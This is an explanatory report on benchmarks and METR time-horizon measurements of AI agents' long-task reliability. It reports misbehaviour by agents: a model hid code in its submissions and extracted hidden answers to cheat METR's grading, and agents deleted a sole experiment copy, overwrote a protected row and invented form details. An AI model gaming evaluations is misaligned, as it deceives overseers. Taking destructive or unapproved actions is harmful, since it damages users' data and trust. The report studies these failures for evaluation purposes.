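The tasks in ShellBench are closer to what people ask a personal assistant to do. Koc and colleagues started with more than ten million requests from users who agreed to share them for research. They grouped similar requests and had developers build realistic tasks from the groups. The typical request is only 43 words long, but the agent must work with a workspace of about 188 files, such as receipts, spreadsheets, chat logs and saved web pages. Some files are out of date, and some emails are phishing attempts.

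The first results, published in November 2026, covered 12 models in five harnesses and 53,100 attempts. A December revision expanded them to 19 models and 84,600 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had the best average in both, at 62.5%. In the December results, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 61.9% of its attempts and GPT-6.1 Sol 61.4%, while the weakest model passed 18.8%. GPT-6.1 Sol also graded most of the attempts, including its own, which is another reason not to take a one-point gap seriously.

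These averages combine three settings for how much reasoning a model does. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 50.5% of attempts at its lowest setting and 66.4% at its highest, the best result for any model at any setting. The highest setting cost about 77 cents per attempt. Even allowing for price differences between models, that low cost suggests a ShellBench task involves far less work than an OSWorld 2.0 task.

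Agents also have to avoid harmful or prohibited steps, such as revealing private information in an email. In the December results, 17.1% of attempts failed at least one safety check. Even among attempts that met every requirement for correctness, 11.2% failed a safety check.

The 17.1% of attempts that failed a safety check would not necessarily all have caused harm. In one task, 646 of 846 attempts failed a check on whether the agent's plan accounted for picking up a child from school. An agent could fail just by omitting the pickup, which a parent would probably notice. The grading may also be too harsh. When people rechecked a sample of safety verdicts, they agreed with 81 of the AI judge's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 failures. The sample is too small to correct the overall rate, but that rate is more likely to be too high than too low.

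### Is all-or-nothing grading too strict?

Most attempts at ShellBench's dinner task failed only because the agent didn't name the files it had used. The pass rate was 26%, but it would have been at least 87% if naming the files had been optional. Choosing the restaurant took some care. A saved listing showed one restaurant as open, but an email showed that it had a private event that evening. Another had a table, but at a more distant branch.

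Koc (2026) defends the strict rule in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, arguing that a single missing requirement can make a piece of work unusable. This is convincing for a payment reconciliation, where a user who doesn't know which files the agent used may have to go through all of them again, but less so for the dinner task. The dinner task is also an extreme case, which Koc chose because the result was so striking. Most ShellBench tasks require the agent to name its sources, but their pass rates might not rise as much as the dinner task's if that requirement were dropped.

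People who track OSWorld 2.0 disagree about which score to use. The research organisation Epoch AI charts the share of tasks an agent completes in full. Steel's *OSWORLD 2.0* leaderboard ranks agents by partial score, because completion rates were too low to separate them well. The choice affected the ranking in the June results. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%), but Opus completed 18.2% of tasks and GPT-5.5 only 13.0%. Steel's argument was reasonable when the best agent completed a fifth of the tasks, but it is weaker now that some complete more than two-fifths.

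Another option is to apply a strict pass mark only to the requirements that matter. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a test of professional work, limits its criteria to things the result must have and treats partial scores as more useful for training models. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of advanced programming, lets an agent fail minor criteria as long as it passes all the central and critical ones. Under that rule, an agent doing the dinner task might have to choose a restaurant that everyone can afford and eat at, but could still pass with the wrong file names. Someone still has to decide in advance what counts as minor, and users won't all agree.

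Tests can also be too lenient. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) applied four further checks to 84 attempts that a benchmark had recorded as passes, and only 19 passed all four. The OSWorld 2.0 researchers describe how an agent asked for the shortest walking route can get full credit for a driving route if the grader checks only the places along the route. Strict rules do not solve this problem, because they can still leave out something important.

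The more useful score depends on whether the user wants to hand over the whole task or is willing to find the agent's mistakes and finish the work.

### Long tasks on live websites

In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 200 tasks on the live web. The Carnegie Mellon researchers collected browsing histories from 248 volunteers and used an AI model to help combine related activities into longer tasks. They then added tasks of their own and some generated by a model.

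In one test task, the agent has to find ten New York surgeons who repair knee ligaments, confirm each surgeon's specialty on an official profile page, enter the details in a spreadsheet, leave all ten pages open and summarise which hospitals come up most often. GPT-5.4 completed the task in 93 steps. The researchers avoided tasks that need a login or have real consequences, such as a purchase, so the test leaves out much of what makes booking a trip difficult.

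An AI judge checks each requirement separately, usually about six per task. In a sample of 120 runs, this method matched human graders' pass or fail decisions 92.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% when a judge gave one overall verdict.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, met every requirement on 44.5% of tasks. It completed 97.8% of the easy tasks, 71.7% of the medium ones and 11.0% of the hard ones. The overall figure is low partly because 109 of the 200 tasks are hard. It would have been 60% with equal numbers of easy, medium and hard tasks.

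Agents also had to stop after 100 steps, which took Opus 4.6 about half an hour and cost $2.50. Opus 4.6 reached this limit on 39% of tasks. When Jang and colleagues allowed 200 steps, it completed considerably more, so the limit caused some of its failures. Opus 4.6 is also several releases old, and given how much scores on OSWorld 2.0 have risen since, current agents would almost certainly do better on Odysseys too.

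### Projects from real jobs

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on projects that might take a person days or weeks. A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, collected finished work from more than 250 experts and turned it into 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. In one task, the agent has to move a running cheetah from one video into another, matching the movement and colours. Others involve laying out a circuit board or extracting figures from a company's annual report.

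Programs grade most of the results against reference files that the agent can't see. Many tasks have a condition that the agent must meet before it gets any credit. For example, instructions for a cutting machine score zero if they would make the tool hit something.

The best agent in the June paper, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, fully passed 24.0% of the public tasks. It passed 38.1% in the easiest group, 22.7% in the middle group and none in the hardest, where agents averaged below 1%. *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), an article in the trade publication PYMNTS, reported on an earlier version of the paper with slightly different figures.

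That headline is now out of date. On nearly the same set of public tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 has since passed 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra 34.2%, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* leaderboard. Scores are higher on a revised set of 122 tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 45.9% on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 47.5% in a more recent summary on Snorkel AI's *OSWORLD 2.0* page. But Opus 5.5 scored about five points higher on the revised set than on the original, so comparing 24.0% with 47.5% would exaggerate the improvement since June. The gain of about 14 points on the original tasks, from 24.0% to 38.2%, is better evidence of progress.

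### What the percentages have in common

| Test | Tasks | Requirements per task | Best published completion rate | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | 108 | about 27 | 44.3% | Claude Opus 5 |
| ShellBench | 100 | typically 7 or 8 | 66.4% | GPT-6.2 Astra, highest effort |
| Odysseys | 200 | about 6 | 44.5% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | 122 | varies | 47.5% | GPT-6.2 Astra |

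In all four tests, the best agents finish a large share of the tasks but fail at least a third. Results are similar on the Remote Labor Index, which uses paid freelance projects and on which Claude Fable 5.2 scores 41.3%. Where researchers report both partial scores and completion rates, the leading agents' partial scores are roughly 25 to 35 points higher. In the three tests that sort tasks by length or difficulty, success drops sharply on the longest or hardest tasks.

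The similar numbers in the table are partly a coincidence. Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 44% of tasks on Odysseys, and Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, completed about the same share on OSWorld 2.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a better comparison of the tests because researchers ran it on three of them. It completed 31.0% of tasks on Odysseys, 8.3% on OSWorld 2.0 and 9.9% on the original Agents' Last Exam.

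Several differences between the tests contribute to this spread. An agent has more chances to fail a task with 27 requirements than one with six. The tests also use different harnesses, graders and limits on how long an agent can work. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.7 a partial score of 20.3% when it has to stop after 150 steps and 49.1% when it can take 500. GPT-5.5, which packs several actions into each step, rises only from 46.7% to 49.5%, so its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrinks from 26.4 percentage points to 0.4.

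Test designers also choose how hard to make the tasks. When ShellBench's reviewers decided which tasks to accept, they considered difficulty, using trial runs by two of the models they later tested. This is reasonable, because a test that every agent passes can't show which is best. But a score of 45% then doesn't mean that agents can do 45% of office work. A sample of everything people do on a computer would include many two-minute jobs like those in the original OSWorld, which agents already complete about 90% of the time.

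## Why do agents fail at tasks whose single steps they can do?

An agent can be very good at single steps and still fail most long tasks, because every step is another chance to make a mistake. In the simplest model, a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right independently with probability p, and one mistake makes the whole task fail. The agent then completes the task with probability p^n.

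| Success per step | 30 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 74% |

Both lengths are realistic. Agents take about 30 steps on a typical task in the original OSWorld, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 in OSWorld 2.0. The table also shows that an agent that cuts its error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% can handle tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

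The model fits these two tests surprisingly well, though partly by luck. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks when it took one action at a time, which under the model means it got about 99.4% of steps right. At that rate it should complete about 83% of 30-step tasks, and *OSWORLD 2.0* reports scores of 79% to 83% for the leading agents on the original test. But if the number of steps were the only problem, agents would also do well on quick tasks. Among the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that a skilled person could finish in under half an hour, agents averaged a partial score above 70% on only 11% and below 30% on 44%.

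### Half-lives

The steps in a task are hard to count, so researchers usually measure its length by the time a skilled person would need. The philosopher Toby Ord adapted the model to this measure in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumed a constant hazard rate, so the agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of human work. An agent with a 50% time horizon of h then completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h), the formula for radioactive decay. With a horizon of one hour, it completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

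The formula also predicts how much the horizon shrinks when users want more reliability. Setting 2^(−t/h) equal to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found a bigger drop in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), where the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would then have an 80% horizon of 10 to 15 minutes, instead of the predicted 19. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) fitted curves to METR's newer set of tasks and found that the 80% horizon was at most a quarter of the 50% horizon for 19 of 20 models.

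An analysis by Gus Hamilton persuaded Ord to revise his view in February 2026. Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton's version adds a second parameter, k, to the half-life model. The probability of success becomes 2^(−(t/h)^k), where t is the task's length and h is the agent's 50% horizon. If k is 1, this is the old model. If k is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. The estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6, and Ord concluded that an agent is most likely to fail early. A k of 0.6 makes the 80% horizon about a seventh of the 50% horizon, so agents are less reliable on short tasks than the half-life model predicts.

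Zhao shows that the curve can't support this conclusion, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of its tasks and five hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon is then about an hour and its 80% horizon about 13 minutes, or 4.5 times shorter, which is within METR's range. Yet its risk of failure never declines during any task. The early failures are mostly on the hard tasks. The risk could still decline during real tasks, but a curve of success against task length isn't enough to tell whether it does.

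The choice of curve matters most to people who need very reliable agents. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only one-twentieth as long. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports no 99% horizon. To measure one, METR would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

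### Tasks that fail every time

Repeated attempts at the same task give better evidence of how much tasks differ in difficulty. In the ShellBench results from Koc and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra passed about half of the tasks on all three tries and failed about a quarter on all three. If the tasks had been equally hard and the tries independent, most tasks would have had a mix of passes and failures.

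Two more tries produced a success after only about a third of GPT-6 Astra's failures. The agent failed 37.5% of single attempts and failed 24.9% of tasks all three times, so after one failure it failed the next two tries about 66% of the time (24.9 ÷ 37.5). If tries were independent at its overall pass rate of 62.5%, that would happen only 14% of the time. Successes also tended to repeat. After one pass, the agent passed the next two tries about 78% of the time, compared with 39% for independent tries.

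METR's software tasks show a similar pattern. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, meaning it was estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take a person that long. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a 50% success rate reflects the mix of tasks as much as the agent's luck on any one of them.

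In a real task, one very hard step can cause nearly all the failures. The simple model leaves this out because it gives every step the same chance of success. One OSWorld 2.0 task involves booking a trip on a site with a promotional pop-up that keeps moving. The agent sees the close button in its screenshot, but the pop-up has moved by the time it clicks. A person can close the pop-up without thinking. An agent that got 299 other steps right would still be stuck, and trying again wouldn't help much.

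Tasks like this are an exception, because they include a step the agent can't do. But an agent can also fail repeatedly at a task when it can do every step. If the model misreads an instruction the same way each time, or always leaves out the same detail, every attempt fails for the same reason. ShellBench's dinner task is probably an example, since naming the files is easy but most attempts left them out. A clearer request might fix that kind of failure, but it wouldn't help with the moving pop-up.

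### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The simple model also assumes that every mistake is final. Suppose the agent notices and repairs a share r of its mistakes in time. The chance that a step does lasting damage is then (1 − p)(1 − r). With 99% success per step, the agent completes 5% of 300-step tasks if it repairs no mistakes, 22% if it repairs half of them, and 74% if it repairs 90%. Repairing 90% of mistakes raises the completion rate as much as making 90% fewer, but the repairs take extra time.

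This only works for mistakes the agent can undo. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark still counted the task as solved.

Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs by several families of models. Of these, 1,851 involved work on a computer's command line, 565 involved fixing software, and 102 involved analysing biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, defined as a decision that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time. After a first mistake, agents failed to solve the task in 69.5% of runs. In 38.5% they never acknowledged the mistake. When they did, an error message had usually prompted them. They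 caught the mistake on their own in only about one run in seven.

However, recovering from a mistake depends on more than noticing it. In software repair, agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved the task in 72% of runs that contained a mistake. On the command line, they usually noticed their first mistake but solved the task in only 19% of such runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A failing software test shows the agent that something is wrong, and a passing one confirms the repair, even if the agent never identifies its mistake. Command-line tasks often lack such a check. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks also differ in difficulty, and the researchers call their findings on recovery directional because they rest on smaller samples.

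Mistakes also come in clusters. In software repair, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. On the command line, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Mistakes are therefore not independent, and one possible cause is self-conditioning, in which a model reads its own earlier mistakes in the record and becomes more likely to make others. But clusters would also appear if some stretches of a task were harder, or if an agent kept acting on one false belief. AI judges classed 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run as fresh, rather than consequences of earlier ones, compared with 39% in the last third. That is consistent with earlier mistakes causing later ones, but it doesn't show that the model makes more mistakes because it reads the earlier ones.

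Zhao's experiments come closer to isolating a cause. He gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, a chain of simple calculations in which each step used the previous result. Some chains had 24 steps and others had 48, but the first 24 were identical. The model got all of the first 24 right in 87% of runs with the short chain and 72% of runs with the long one. A second small model showed a bigger drop. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in the first model and about half in the second.

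Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate result. Its error rate fell back to the level of a short task. The fresh start removed the model's own earlier work, which should help if self-conditioning causes the errors, but it also shortened the lists, so the test can't show which change reduced the errors. These are small models doing arithmetic, and neither was acting as an agent. Still, the results undermine the assumption, shared by the p^n and half-life models, that a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one.

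### Constraints, updates and checks

OSWorld 2.0 found that agents could usually click, type and write code well enough. Their failures more often came from losing track of what the task required.

In one task, the agent must approve purchases and enter them in a workbook. While it reads one request, a chat message changes a rule, and a later correction changes the budget and the permitted vendors. Agents tended to stick with the plan they had already made. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row. Claude Opus 4.7 kept the workbook intact but missed an approval. Both agents could read a message and fill in a row, but neither kept track of all the requirements as they changed.

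In a visa task with missing financial evidence that only the user could supply, the weaker agents submitted the application without asking for it. In an expense-claim task, an agent read the account-code rules and checked the bank charges, but then submitted the form with wrong fields or missing documents. It had lost precise details, such as daily allowances, during the hundreds of steps between finding them and using them. The researchers attribute this to keeping such details only in the model's running reasoning, where they are easy to lose.

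The researchers also measured what agents spent their effort on. Interpreting the screen took the largest share, at 15.5%, while checking results took 9.8%. Every model spent less than 7% on recovering from mistakes and repairing them. These agents failed most of their tasks, so a lack of mistakes doesn't explain the low share. More effort on repairs wouldn't necessarily help, though. MiniMax M3 spent the largest share on repairs and still scored zero on 45% of its runs.

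### How failures change as tasks get longer

These cases show how agents fail, but not whether task length itself causes the failures. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this by making tasks longer, either by adding necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. It covers more than 3,100 runs by 2025 models such as GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

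On operating-system and database tasks, success held up fairly well at first and then dropped sharply. On web tasks, it collapsed after only a small extension. If the error rate were constant, each added part would multiply the success rate by the same factor, so the largest losses would come first. The early plateau suggests instead that the risk per step rises as tasks grow, as it did in Zhao's experiments, though the later additions may also have been harder in themselves.

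Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven categories, and a single run can belong to several.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | The agent acts on the wrong profile because a page has not finished loading |
| Instruction | It changes permissions on every file, although the user excluded some |
| False assumption | It invents a name and email address to fill in a form |
| Planning | It deletes a backup before the data transfer is complete |
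| Forgetting | It puts a refurbished item in the basket, although the user wanted a new one |
| Accumulated errors | It leaves a filter out of an early table, and every later result is wrong |
| Memory limit | It loses earlier figures when they drop out of the context window |

Forgetting and memory limits look alike to the user but need different remedies. When a model forgets an instruction, the instruction is still in the context window but the model fails to act on it, so a larger window would not help. Four of the seven categories (environment, instruction, planning and accumulated errors) made up 72.5% of failures. An AI judge assigned the categories, and the researchers checked it on only 40 runs. On those runs, it agreed with a human annotator more closely than two human annotators agreed with each other, which suggests that the categories are somewhat blurry.

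Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures dominate long tasks, and that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix them. Their evidence doesn't fully support the second claim, because they didn't compare successive generations of models. Completion rates on OSWorld 2.0 have risen considerably since June, so newer models must have reduced some of these failures, although the scores don't show which.

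Rahman and colleagues reach a similar view of planning using a different method. Their AI judges sorted 6,967 mistakes from the software and command-line runs into 78 types. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, were the largest group at 45%, followed by planning mistakes at 24%. But only 35% of the faulty actions were new mistakes rather than results of earlier ones, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes. A long list of rejected commands may therefore come from one false assumption, such as that the computer has a program it lacks, in which case fixing only the commands would not correct the cause.

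This account doesn't fit the roughly 43% of failed runs in which the annotators found no single turning point and the failure built up gradually. In 84.1% of the failed software and command-line runs, the last step was correct in itself, so a user who sees only the final message would often have no reason to suspect a problem.

### What more computation and better harnesses have fixed

More reasoning helps most models, but by very different amounts. On ShellBench, 18 of 19 models scored higher at their highest effort setting than at their lowest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 29.8% to 48.9%, while Claude Fable 5.2 gained only 2.9 points and Gemini 4 Carbon lost 4.1. The gains don't show which mistakes the models avoided.

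A higher step limit helps only an agent that would otherwise run out of steps. GPT-5.5 completed about 14% of OSWorld 2.0 tasks whether it could take 150, 300 or 500 steps, so most of its failures must have had other causes. The results don't clearly support OSWorld 2.0's claim that extra computation raises partial scores more than it raises completion rates. Claude Opus 4.8 used about six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 and had a partial score only about five points higher, but it completed about 60% more tasks. The two models also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of computation.

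Changing the harness to allow several tool calls in one step had a more direct effect. Claude Opus 4.7's completion rate rose from 13.9% to 18.2%, and it needed half as many steps. Claude Opus 4.8's rate rose from 18.5% to 20.6%. Fewer steps mean fewer pauses in which the screen can change before the agent acts. But the gains amount to about five tasks and two tasks out of 108, so chance could explain much of them.

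Splitting up a task should help with problems caused by length. Zhao's fresh start is a simple version of what a harness does when it hands part of a job to a sub-agent. In his test, though, the new task began from an intermediate result he knew was correct. A sub-agent that receives a wrong total from an expense claim will carry the error forward.

Someone or something therefore has to check the work, and general-purpose models are poor at this. Rahman and colleagues asked six of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in a run. The best identified the exact step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of command-line runs. The researchers also trained a much smaller model, Scout, on the annotated mistakes and used it to choose among several attempts at each task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, this raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%.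 The gains were smaller in software repair (75.6% to 78.0%) and in biological data analysis (50.1% to 53.2%), a field Scout's training had not covered.

Choosing among attempts makes an agent more reliable only on tasks that it sometimes completes. If the agent never asks the visa applicant for the missing evidence, all five of its attempts will be incomplete, and the checker can only pick the best of them. The method also requires that the rejected attempts can be discarded, as a programmer can do with extra versions of a repair. A family can't let an agent buy five sets of plane tickets and keep only the best one.

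## How fast has the length of tasks agents can finish been growing?

In March 2025 the best AI models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. By November 2026 this task length, called the 50% time horizon, was up to 27 hours for the best public models, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from METR. They estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months, roughly half the seven months that METR estimated in 2025. Rapid growth is well established, but the exact figures are less certain, partly because METR has had to change its tasks twice as they became too easy for the models.

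### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's method starts with tasks of very different lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 of them in the first version of the method. One of the shortest, picking the shell script out of four file names, takes about three seconds. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run up to 30 times faster.

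METR then times skilled people as they attempt the tasks. They work in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, have about five years of experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. They made more than 800 attempts at the first 170 tasks, taking 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. METR estimates the length when it has no reliable measurements.

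Next, METR runs the model on each task six times. A program scores the runs, and people review any that look like cheating. METR then fits a curve to the results, which Zhao writes as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t) is the predicted success rate on tasks that take a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm of the odds of success falls linearly with the logarithm of human time. The fit uses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to tasks from large groups of similar ones, so that a dozen crossword puzzles don't count as a dozen separate tests.

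Suppose an agent passes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 4 to 1/4, a factor of 16, while the task length rises by the same factor, so β is 1. The curve crosses 50% halfway between the two lengths on a logarithmic scale, at √(15 × 240) = 60 minutes. The agent has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and the curve predicts that it would pass about 6% of 16-hour tasks. Real results don't fall exactly on a curve, so the fitted curve only approximates them.

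The 80% horizon is always the 50% horizon divided by 4^(1/β), so the roughly fivefold gap METR finds between the two corresponds to a β of about 0.86.

### What a 27-hour horizon does not mean

A 27-hour horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go. The hours also don't add up across separate jobs. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

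A model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do 27 hours of somebody's job. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons in other fields can be far longer or shorter. Even within software, the task lengths are based on how long a newcomer would take. When METR had contractors fix issues in its own code, they took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, an hour of a contractor's work would take a maintainer 3 to 12 minutes. An agent's horizon on an experienced employee's work is therefore likely to be much shorter than the published one.

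The tasks are also unusually tidy. METR rates them on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes during the task or whether resources are limited. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average task scores 3.2 out of 16 and none scores above 8. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks. Using tidy tasks therefore seems to inflate the horizon more than it distorts the growth rate, at least within the limited range of messiness METR tested.

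### From two seconds to 27 hours

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | First suite |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | First suite |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | First suite |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | Time Horizon 1.1 |
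| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | Time Horizon 1.1 |
| Best public models | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours | New suite |

Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizons of models released from 2019 to early 2025 and found that horizons doubled about every seven months. They suspected that growth had sped up in 2024, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, supports that suspicion. The doubling time for all models since 2019 was still 196 days (just over six months, which METR rounds to seven), but it was 131 days (4.3 months) for models released since 2023 and 89 days (2.9 months) for models released since 2024.

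The January estimate for models since 2024 was already shorter than November's 3.6 months. The two estimates cover different models and tasks, so this doesn't show that progress has slowed since January. It does mean the fall from seven months to 3.6 is a poor measure of how much progress has accelerated, because much of the difference comes from which years are included in the fit.

Comparing models on the same suite avoids some of these problems. Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and its horizon on the same tasks was 5.3 times as long. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. This agrees well with the November figure, though it is based on only two models.

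### 4.2 months or 3.6?

The headline numbers seem inconsistent. Growing from one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.75 doublings, which over the 20 months from March 2025 to November 2026 is one every 4.2 months. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months from one hour, it would have reached 47 hours.

The two numbers can differ because the first uses only the endpoints, while a fitted trend also uses the models in between. An early model may lie above the trend line and a late one below it. For example, a line that passes through 45 minutes in March 2025 and 35 hours in November 2026 has a doubling time of 3.6 months, even if the models measured in those months had horizons of one hour and 27 hours.

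The endpoints are also approximate. Kwa and colleagues originally estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes, and starting from that figure shortens the doubling time in the simple calculation to 4.0 months. The trend also uses the models' release dates, which can be months before METR publishes its results.

The change of tasks is probably the bigger problem. The new tasks may be harder for their length than the old ones, which would give the same model a shorter horizon on them. This could explain why growth appears to slow sharply in 2026 when the table is read as a single series. Going from 12 hours in February to 27 in November implies a doubling time of about eight months. The 12-hour estimate was also extremely uncertain. A fit across many models is a better guide to the pace than either comparison.

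Some press reports add a third number, such as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which describes tasks of about a working week. A working week is usually closer to 40 hours than to 27, which is about three and a half eight-hour days.

### Why METR had to change its tasks

The estimate of a model's horizon can change even when the model does not. When METR moved from its first suite to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Estimates tended to fall for older models and rise for newer ones, which made recent growth look faster. METR had added 73 tasks to the suite. It had also removed 15 and revised 53, often because their instructions were confusing, their scoring was wrong or they were easy to cheat on. METR also changed the software that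 ran the tests, but this had little effect.

The main reason for the revision was a shortage of long tasks. The tasks used for the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 of them between one and four hours, the range where the best models of 2025 scored. Time Horizon 1.1 raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

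To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs shorter tasks that the agent usually passes and longer ones that it usually fails. By early 2026 the best models passed nearly everything except a few of the longest tasks, so the estimate depended on those few. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The upper end is about twice the length of the longest tasks in the first suite. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the central estimate of 12 hours literally. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

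When so few tasks matter, small choices in the analysis have large effects. METR first estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, then found a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

The 80% horizon matters most to users who need a reliable agent, but an additional problem makes it less trustworthy than the 50% horizon. The first estimate of the 80% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 63 minutes, while its 50% horizon at the time was nearly 14 times as long. METR (2026) cautions that the two horizons are not fully independent, because the fitted curve has only two parameters. If a new model does better on very long tasks, the curve gets flatter, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the model is no worse at short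 tasks.

Cheating made the time horizon even harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use for grading. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. Counting them as failures may understate what the model could have done without cheating, while counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do.

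The suite METR introduced in November 2026 includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The suite can therefore measure agents on longer tasks, but timing how long people take is still a problem, as Faisal reports that most of the human times are estimates.

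METR probably estimates how long people need for long tasks because measuring it would be expensive. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks longer than a minute or so. At that rate, getting four successful times for a 27-hour task would take about eight attempts and, if the failures lasted as long as the successes, more than 200 hours of skilled work. METR would have to pay for that much work for each task of similar length.

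### Do the horizons survive reanalysis?

METR's curve assumes that equal ratios of human time are equal steps in difficulty, so going from 3 minutes to 30 should be as big a step for an AI model as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data, and used the same spline for all the models.

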